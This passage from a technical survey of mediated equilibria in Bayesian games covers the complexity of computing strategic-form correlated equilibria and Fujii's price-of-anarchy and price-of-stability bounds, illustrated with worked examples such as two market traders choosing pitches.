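$$T = \left(\frac{\log|A_i|}{\epsilon^2}\right)^{O(1/\epsilon)}$$

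rounds. This does not depend on the number of types at all, but it is still enormous. With two actions, ten levels and blocks of 35, the error is about 0.2 and the number of rounds is $35^{10}$, or about $3 \times 10^{15}$.

Other learning methods may not do much better. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) studies extensive-form games, in which players may move several times. It proves that even a learner with unlimited computing power sometimes needs exponentially many rounds to reduce average swap regret to one over some polynomial in $d$, where $d$ is now the dimension of the learner's strategy set. Bayesian games could still be easier, because they are the special case in which each player moves once.

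### Computing an SFCE without learning

A lower bound for learning does not rule out computing an equilibrium in some other way. For comparison, finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even for two players with complete information, so finding a BNE is at least as hard. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, and its complete problems are the hardest in it. No polynomial-time algorithm for them is known, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

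Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD*, prove that finding an exact equilibrium of the SFCE kind is no harder than this. Their result covers extensive-form games in which players remember what they have seen and done. A Bayesian game with its payoffs listed in full is one of these, so the result applies to SFCEs. The algorithm has three steps:

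1. Find an extremely accurate approximate Nash equilibrium. This is the only step that needs the power of PPAD.
2. Replace this equilibrium with a distribution over a short list of plan profiles, without changing what any player could gain by switching from one plan to another.
3. Use a linear program to adjust the probabilities on the list until nobody can gain at all.

The third step works because, for any list this short, the smallest possible gain from disobeying is either zero or larger than a tiny number that depends only on the game. If the approximate equilibrium in the first step has an error below that number, the smallest possible gain must be zero.

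The list has at most

$$1 + \sum_i d_i(d_i + 1)$$

profiles, where $d_i = |\Theta_i|(|A_i| - 1)$ in a Bayesian game. For two players with ten types and two actions each, a mediator therefore needs at most 221 of the 1,048,576 profiles to implement some SFCE.

It is less clear whether finding an SFCE is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. Cheval and colleagues prove that it is as hard in two-player extensive-form games if the list must be shorter than certain limits. Their proof uses a game in which the players move many times, so it does not carry over to Bayesian games. Anagnostides and colleagues prove a similar result, also with a limit on the list's length, for a broader class of games in which each player chooses a point in a polytope. Their result is unconditional at extremely high accuracy, but at moderate accuracy it assumes the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, which concerns the hardness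 of finding approximate solutions. OpenAI has announced a proof of this conjecture, but Anagnostides and colleagues are not relying on it until human experts verify it. They say the problem is still open for extensive-form games when the list's length is not limited. None of these results gives a polynomial-time algorithm for SFCEs in Bayesian games when the required accuracy is part of the input, or rules one out.

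The other classes have no such gap. In the agent normal form, each player has only a few actions, so existing polynomial-time methods for correlated equilibria with many players can compute an exact ANFCE. For communication equilibria that are also representable, Fujii shows that the rules $(\psi, \phi)$ cover every linear deviation. In 2025, Constantinos Daskalakis and co-authors found an algorithm that computes equilibria in which no player gains from such a deviation. As the required accuracy increases, its running time grows only with the number of digits, which improves on simulating Fujii's learners.

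### Finding one equilibrium or the best one

A mediator usually wants a good equilibrium rather than just any equilibrium, and this changes the order of difficulty. For two players whose payoffs are listed in full:

| Class | Finding some equilibrium | Finding the one with the highest welfare |
|---|---|---|
| **BNE** | PPAD-complete | NP-hard |
| **SFCE** | Polynomial for any fixed error; in PPAD for an exact one | NP-hard |
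| **ANFCE** | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| **Representable communication equilibrium** | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| **Communication equilibrium** | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| **Bayesian solution** | Polynomial | Polynomial |

The last two classes are easy to compute because a linear program can describe them directly. If two players each have ten types and two actions, a type-wise distribution has 400 entries. Obedience adds a few dozen inequalities, and truthfulness requires extra variables for what each type could earn after each lie and recommendation. Welfare is linear in the entries, so the program can maximize it.

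For the first four classes, the difficulty comes from representability. In a game where the players have identical payoffs, the best profile of plans is a BNE, so it belongs to all four classes, and no distribution over plans can do better. Finding the best equilibrium in any of these classes therefore means finding the best plans, which can be as hard as the maximum cut problem. A mediator who can ask for the players' types avoids this difficulty.

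With many players, even listing the payoffs can take too long, and finding the best correlated equilibrium is generally hard even without private information. The gap between finding the best equilibrium and finding some equilibrium is wider still in extensive-form games. *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (2025) proves that it is PSPACE-hard to decide whether some equilibrium of the SFCE kind reaches a given level of welfare. According to Cheval and colleagues, Horn has since strengthened this to EXPTIME-hardness, which unconditionally rules out a polynomial-time algorithm. Finding some equilibrium of the same kind is in PPAD, so it is much easier unless several widely held beliefs about complexity are wrong.

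### Committing before seeing the advice

In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a player decides whether to follow the mediator before hearing the recommendation. If she declines, she chooses her own action without hearing it. Under complete information, players with low external regret reach coarse correlated equilibria, just as players with low swap regret reach correlated equilibria.

In Bayesian games, the strategic form and the agent normal form give different coarse equilibria. Let $g_i(\theta_i, a_i')$ be what player $i$ gains, on average over the whole game, if type $\theta_i$ always plays $a_i'$ and her other types follow the advice. An agent-normal-form coarse equilibrium requires

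$$g_i(\theta_i, a_i') \le 0 \quad \text{for every } \theta_i \text{ and } a_i',$$

because each type decides for itself whether to take part. In the strategic form, the player decides for all her types at once. If she declines, she must commit to an entire plan $s_i'$, so the condition is only

$$\sum_{\theta_i} g_i\big(\theta_i, s_i'(\theta_i)\big) \le 0 \quad \text{for every } s_i'.$$

If every term is at most zero, so is the sum. Every agent-normal-form coarse equilibrium is therefore a strategic-form one. With $\Pi_{ANFC}$ and $\Pi_{SFC}$ for the two coarse sets,

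$$\Pi_{SF} \subseteq \Pi_{ANF} \subseteq \Pi_{ANFC} \subseteq \Pi_{SFC}.$$

The order of the two forms reverses because their players differ in two ways. A strategic-form player sees her whole plan, which gives her more ways to disobey if she decides after receiving the advice. If she decides before receiving it, she has no plan to see, and the only remaining difference is that she cannot accept the advice for one type and refuse it for another, which gives her fewer ways to disobey.

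For example, suppose that player 2 in the guessing game picks 1 or 2 with equal probability. The mediator's advice makes type B match every time but makes type A match only a third of the time and miss otherwise. Type A expects 1/3 and type B expects 1/2, so player 1 expects 5/12 before learning her type. Any plan she could commit to without advice would give her at most 3/8, so she accepts, because type B's gain from the advice outweighs type A's loss. The outcome is therefore a coarse equilibrium of the strategic form. It is not one of the agent normal form, because type A, choosing for herself, would refuse the advice and earn 1/2 by playing 0.

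Several years before Fujii's work, Jason Hartline, Vasilis Syrgkanis and Éva Tardos showed in *No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games* (2015) that players with low external regret converge to a Bayesian coarse correlated equilibrium, the agent-normal-form version. Each type learns separately which action has done best, without needing to know what the player's other types have done. Fujii's learners also compare each type's record with those of the other types, and so reach a smaller set of equilibria.

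## How much social welfare each class guarantees or allows

Players who learn quickly may still end up in a bad equilibrium, and a mediator who can compute equilibria may find no good one among them. Two ratios measure this. The price of anarchy (PoA) is the social welfare of the worst equilibrium in a class, divided by the highest welfare possible. The price of stability (PoS) is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. For a class $\Pi$,

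$$\mathrm{PoA}_\Pi = \frac{\min_{\pi \in \Pi} W(\pi)}{\mathrm{OPT}}, \qquad \mathrm{PoS}_\Pi = \frac{\max_{\pi \in \Pi} W(\pi)}{\mathrm{OPT}},$$

where $v_{SW}$ is social welfare and

$$W(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\theta)}\big[v_{SW}(\theta; a)\big], \qquad \mathrm{OPT} = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \rho}\Big[\max_a v_{SW}(\theta; a)\Big].$$

A larger class keeps all the equilibria of a smaller one and may add better or worse ones, so its PoA is the same or lower and its PoS is the same or higher. Bayes Nash equilibria (BNEs) therefore have the highest PoA and the lowest PoS of all the classes, and Bayesian solutions have the lowest PoA and the highest PoS of the four main classes.

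The maximum in OPT is inside the expectation, so the optimal actions can depend on everyone's types, and even the best plans may achieve less welfare than OPT. In the matching game, where plans win at most 3/4 of the time, the PoS is 3/4 for BNEs, SFCEs and ANFCEs, and 1 for communication equilibria and Bayesian solutions. The PoA is 1/2 for all five classes. Exactly one of a player's two actions wins, whatever the other player does, so she would disobey any advice that made her win less than half the time. Independent coin tosses, which are a BNE, win exactly half the time.

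Fujii separates the two sources of loss by writing the PoA as a product:

$$\mathrm{PoA}_\Pi = \frac{\min_{\pi \in \Pi} W(\pi)}{\max_s \mathbb{E}_\theta[v_{SW}(\theta; s(\theta))]} \cdot \frac{\max_s \mathbb{E}_\theta[v_{SW}(\theta; s(\theta))]}{\mathrm{OPT}}.$$

The first factor compares the worst equilibrium with the best profile of plans, and the second is the strategy representability gap.

### Smoothness

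Most lower bounds on the PoA come from a property called smoothness. Suppose first that there is no private information and that welfare is the sum of the players' payoffs. A game is $(\lambda, \mu)$-smooth if there is a target profile $a^*$ such that, for every action profile $a$,

$$\sum_i v_i(a_i^*, a_{-i}) \;\ge\; \lambda\,\mathrm{OPT} - \mu\, v_{SW}(a).$$

Each term on the left is what one player would earn by switching to her part of the target while the others stayed put. If current welfare is low, these payoffs must add up to a lot. The bound then follows in three steps:

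1. In equilibrium, no player gains by switching to her part of the target, so each already expects at least $\mathbb{E}[v_i(a_i^*, a_{-i})]$.
2. Adding this up over the players gives $W \ge \lambda\,\mathrm{OPT} - \mu W$.
3. Rearranging gives $W \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\mu}\,\mathrm{OPT}$.

The argument considers each player switching to a fixed action, whatever the mediator recommended, so it also covers coarse correlated equilibria. Vasilis Syrgkanis and Éva Tardos use a weaker property, conditional smoothness, in which the action a player switches to may depend on the one she was about to take. This works for correlated equilibria but not for coarse ones, where players must decide whether to deviate before hearing the recommendation.

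With private information, the target depends on everyone's types, so a player does not know which action to switch to. The usual solution is for her to sample types for the other players from the prior and play her part of the target for those types. If types are independent, the sampled types have the same distribution as the real ones, whatever her own type is.

In *The Price of Anarchy in Games of Incomplete Information* (2014), Roughgarden defines smoothness for such games and shows that, under this condition, price-of-anarchy bounds for pure Nash equilibria with known types also hold for Bayes Nash equilibria. The theorem requires independent types, and Roughgarden notes that no general version exists for correlated types. Syrgkanis obtains a similar result in *Bayesian Games and the Smoothness Framework* (2012). In one application, to first-price auctions where people bid on several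 items separately and have valuations from a class that excludes complementary items, he raises the guaranteed share of optimal welfare from 25% to about 63%.

### From BNEs to communication equilibria

Fujii extends the $\lambda/(1+\mu)$ bound from BNEs to communication equilibria that are strategy-representable, which are the equilibria that players with low untruthful swap regret approach. The theorem has two assumptions besides conditional smoothness and welfare equal to the sum of payoffs:

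- The players' types are independent.
- Each player's payoff depends on her own type and on everyone's actions, but not on the others' types.

Both are natural when a type is a personal preference, such as how much a bidder likes a painting. The matching game violates the second, because the winning actions depend on both types.

The proof considers a player of type $\theta_i$ who draws an imaginary type profile $\theta'$ from the prior. She reports $\theta_i'$ to the mediator, hears her advice, and then plays her part of the target for the profile $(\theta_i, \theta_{-i}')$. In equilibrium this cannot benefit her. Because types are independent, $\theta_{-i}$ and $\theta_{-i}'$ can trade places in the expectation. Adding up over players and applying smoothness gives

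$$W(\pi) \;\ge\; \lambda\,\mathrm{OPT} - \mu\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta, \theta'}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\theta')}\big[v_{SW}(\theta; a)\big].$$

The last expectation is the welfare if the players had types $\theta$ but received advice meant for an unrelated profile $\theta'$. We need to show that this is at most $W(\pi)$. Swapping the others' real and imaginary types again turns player $i$'s share of this welfare into what she would earn by reporting a random type and then obeying the advice. Truthfulness means she cannot gain this way either, so $W(\pi) \ge \lambda\,\mathrm{OPT} - \mu W(\pi)$, and the bound follows.

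Fujii uses representability to write the advice as entries of plans. A lie then changes only the liar's own entry, which makes it easy to see that the swaps are valid. The same two steps work directly with $\pi$, because the truthfulness condition already accounts for how a lie changes the others' advice. The argument therefore covers communication equilibria that plans cannot produce, and Fujii's later study of submodular welfare drops representability in this way. The proof still relies on truthfulness, so it does not cover ANFCEs that are obedient but not truthful.

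Fujii proves a similar bound of $\lambda/\max\{1, \mu\}$ for auctions. Welfare in an auction is the total value of the items to the bidders who win them, since payments only move money to the seller. The smoothness condition subtracts $\mu$ times the payments instead of $\mu$ times welfare. The bound covers first-price, second-price and all-pay auctions, and combinations of them held simultaneously or in sequence, assuming that no bidder ends up with a negative payoff. For the coarse equilibria that simpler learners reach, *No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games* had already used smoothness proofs for games with public information to show that welfare is near-optimal.

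### Two traders and two pitches

Fujii applies these ideas in *The power of mediators* to games where players are substitutes for one another, so that each contributes less when others are already contributing. Formally, welfare is a function $f$ of the set of chosen actions. It is monotone, meaning that adding an action never lowers it, and submodular, meaning that an action adds no more to a larger set than to a smaller one:

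$$f(X \cup \{u\}) - f(X) \;\ge\; f(Y \cup \{u\}) - f(Y) \qquad \text{whenever } X \subseteq Y \text{ and } u \notin Y.$$

Such a game is a valid utility game if the players' payoffs add up to at most the welfare and each player earns at least what she adds to the welfare. It is a basic utility game if each player earns exactly what she adds. Adrian Vetta introduced both kinds in 2002. Fujii's Bayesian examples include commuters choosing trains and volunteers choosing tasks, where a player's type determines which options she has or how much she values them.

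Fujii illustrates valid utility games with two players who each choose a resource, where one player has priority if both choose the same resource. Suppose two market traders choose between pitches A and B, but the junior trader's stall fits only on pitch A. A pitch brings in 1 if anyone uses it. If both traders choose the same pitch, the senior trader takes the full 1.

Welfare is highest, at 2, when the senior trader uses B. But the senior trader earns 1 on either pitch, so both using A is also an equilibrium, with a welfare of 1. The PoA is therefore 1/2. Vetta proved that no valid utility game has a lower PoA for Nash equilibria, and Roughgarden extended this to correlated equilibria. The proof is the smoothness argument with $\lambda = \mu = 1$. A player who switches to her part of the optimum earns at least what she adds, and by submodularity these additions sum to at least $\mathrm{OPT}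 - W$, where $W$ is the current welfare. In equilibrium no player gains by switching, so $W \ge \mathrm{OPT} - W$.

Now suppose that the junior trader's stall fits only one of the pitches, each with probability 1/2, and that only the junior trader knows which. The welfare in each class is:

| Class | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| **BNE, SFCE and ANFCE** | 3/2 | 3/2 |
| **Communication equilibrium** | 3/2 | 2 |
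| **Bayesian solution** | 1 | 2 |

If the senior trader has no information about the junior trader's type, the two end up on the same pitch half the time under any plan. A mediator who asks the junior trader for their type can send the senior trader to the other pitch every time. The junior trader is willing to report truthfully, and the senior trader has no reason to disobey.

A mediator who already knows the type can do this too, but can also send the senior trader to the junior trader's pitch every time. The senior trader obeys because he still earns 1, and the junior trader has no other option. If the mediator had to rely on a report, the junior trader would name the wrong pitch to keep the right one free. The junior trader's ability to lie therefore preserves the welfare guarantee of 3/2.

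### What plans can lose

If types are independent and welfare is monotone and submodular, the best profile of plans achieves at least $1 - 1/e \approx 0.632$ of the optimum. To prove this, Fujii has each player imagine the other players' types and play her part of the optimum for those types and her own. Each action is then as likely as in the optimum, but the players no longer coordinate. By a known result on submodular functions, replacing coordinated choices with independent ones of the same probabilities loses at most a fraction $1/e$ of the welfare. For example, if $n$ players should each take a different one of $n$ resources but instead choose independently and uniformly at random, each resource goes unused with probability $(1 - 1/n)^n$, which approaches $1/e$.

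No better bound is possible. Suppose there are 1,000 players and 1,000 resources, and each player can use only about 14 of the resources, selected at random. Someone who saw all the selections could almost always give every player a different resource, for a welfare of about 1,000. Players who know only their own selections can cover at most about 637 resources on average, whatever plans they use.

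When types are correlated, plans can do far worse. Suppose 100 players each receive a card with ten numbers from 1 to 100. In one position, chosen at random, all the players' numbers are different. In each of the other nine positions, all the players have the same number. Each player picks one position on her card, and welfare is the number of distinct position-number pairs they pick.

If everyone picks the special position, welfare is 100. But a player who sees only her own card cannot tell which position is special, so she picks it with probability 1/10. On average, ten players pick it and the others add at most nine combinations in total, so plans achieve at most 19. With $n$ players and $\sqrt n$ positions, plans achieve less than $2/\sqrt n$ of the optimum. Fujii proves that the ratio of plans' welfare to the optimum never falls below about $1/(3.6\sqrt n)$ in these games when $n$ is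 a square number, so the worst-case ratio is of order $1/\sqrt n$.

This limit relies on one welfare function for all type profiles. In the earlier example where plans achieve only $1/n$ of the optimum, no such function exists because the value of naming a number depends on the other players' types.

### Bounds for each class

Fujii's bounds describe the worst game of each kind, so a particular game may do better. For the PoA, the games are valid utility games, and for the PoS, they are basic utility games:

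| | BNE, SFCE and ANFCE | Communication equilibrium | Bayesian solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PoA, independent types** | 1/2 | 1/2 | between 0.316 and 0.441 |
| **PoA, correlated types** | order of $1/\sqrt n$ | order of $1/\sqrt n$ | order of $1/\sqrt n$ |
| **PoS, independent types** | $1 - 1/e \approx 0.632$ | between 0.632 and 0.8 | 1 |
| **PoS, correlated types** | order of $1/\sqrt n$ | at most 0.8 | 1 |

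Even the worst equilibrium in each class achieves at least half the welfare of the best plans, because each player could switch to her part of those plans. Multiplying this half by the strategy representability gap gives a lower bound of $\tfrac12(1 - 1/e) \approx 0.316$ for independent types and one of order $1/\sqrt n$ for correlated types.

For independent types, Fujii raises the guarantee from 0.316 to 1/2 for every class except Bayesian solutions. The improvement comes from letting players aim for the optimum itself, again using imaginary types. This works only if a player's true type doesn't influence what the others do when she deviates. In a communication equilibrium, she can ensure this by reporting a random type. In an SFCE or ANFCE, the others' advice never depends on her type. In a Bayesian solution, the mediator knows her type and can base the others' advice on it, so the condition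 can fail.

The upper bound of 0.441 comes from a larger version of the traders' game, with $n$ pitches, $n/2$ senior traders who can use any pitch, and $n/2$ junior traders whose stalls each fit only one pitch, chosen at random. The mediator pairs each senior trader with a junior one and sends both to the junior trader's pitch. Senior traders on the same pitch split its takings. Every pitch looks equally crowded to a senior trader, so senior traders have no reason to disobey. For large $n$, the traders use about $0.393n$ pitches. The optimum is about $0.893n$, with each senior trader on a separate, otherwise empty pitch, so the ratio is about 0.440.

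Changing the proportions of senior and junior traders lowers this slightly, but it stays far from 0.316. Nobody knows where in this range the true value lies, or whether Bayesian solutions can also fall below 1/2 in basic utility games.

**Best equilibria.** In a basic utility game, a player who switches actions changes her own payoff by exactly as much as she changes welfare. The welfare-maximizing actions are therefore a Nash equilibrium when the types are known. If a mediator who knows the types recommends these actions, no player gains by disobeying at any type profile. The recommendations form a Bayesian solution with optimal welfare, so the PoS is 1.

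The same reasoning applies to plans, because the strategic form of a Bayesian basic utility game is a basic utility game. The profile of plans with the highest social welfare is a BNE, and no SFCE or ANFCE achieves higher welfare. The PoS of these classes therefore equals the strategy representability gap.

Communication equilibria fall short of the optimum when players want to mislead the mediator. In Fujii's example, resources X, Y and Z are worth 2, 1 and a tiny amount $\varepsilon$. Player 1 has no choice to make. She takes Z if she has her first type and X if she has her second, with equal probability. Player 2 takes either both X and Z, or only Y. Welfare is the total value of the resources that at least one player takes:

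| | Player 2 takes X and Z | Player 2 takes Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 takes Z** | $2 + \varepsilon$ | $1 + \varepsilon$ |
| **Player 1 takes X** | $2 + \varepsilon$ | 3 |

Optimal welfare averages $(5 + \varepsilon)/2$. To reach it, the mediator has to tell player 2 to take Y only when player 1 takes X. But each player's payoff is the welfare that she alone adds, so both of player 1's types want player 2 to take Y. Whichever type is less likely to get this would lie, so the mediator has to treat both reports alike. Player 2 then learns nothing about player 1's type and prefers X and Z, which add $(2 + \varepsilon)/2$ on average, to Y, which adds 1. Welfare is therefore always $2 + \varepsilon$, or about 4/5 of the optimum.

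The whole loss comes from a type who would gain only $\varepsilon$ by lying. If she ignored such a small gain, the mediator could reach the optimum. The example therefore shows that exact communication equilibria can be suboptimal, but it is little evidence of how much welfare would be lost if players ignored small gains from deviating.

### Choosing a mediator

How much a mediator should know depends on who will choose the equilibrium. The PoS matters more if the mediator is competent and wants high welfare, and access to the types can then only help. If the mediator may be careless or hostile, the PoA matters more. With independent types, a mediator who has to ask the players for their types cannot reduce welfare below half the optimum in a valid utility game, but one who can look them up sometimes can.

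The case for letting the mediator know the types is stronger when types are correlated. BNEs already guarantee only on the order of $1/\sqrt n$ of the optimal welfare, so a mediator who knows the types can lower that guarantee by at most a constant factor. The possible benefit is much larger, because in a basic utility game such a mediator can always reach the optimum, while plans may achieve only about $1/\sqrt n$ of it.

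Giving the mediator access to the types does not help if the obstacle is what the players want. In the original traders' game, everyone knows that the junior trader can use only pitch A. If A brings in slightly more than B, the senior trader always chooses A, and welfare stays at about half the optimum whatever the mediator knows.
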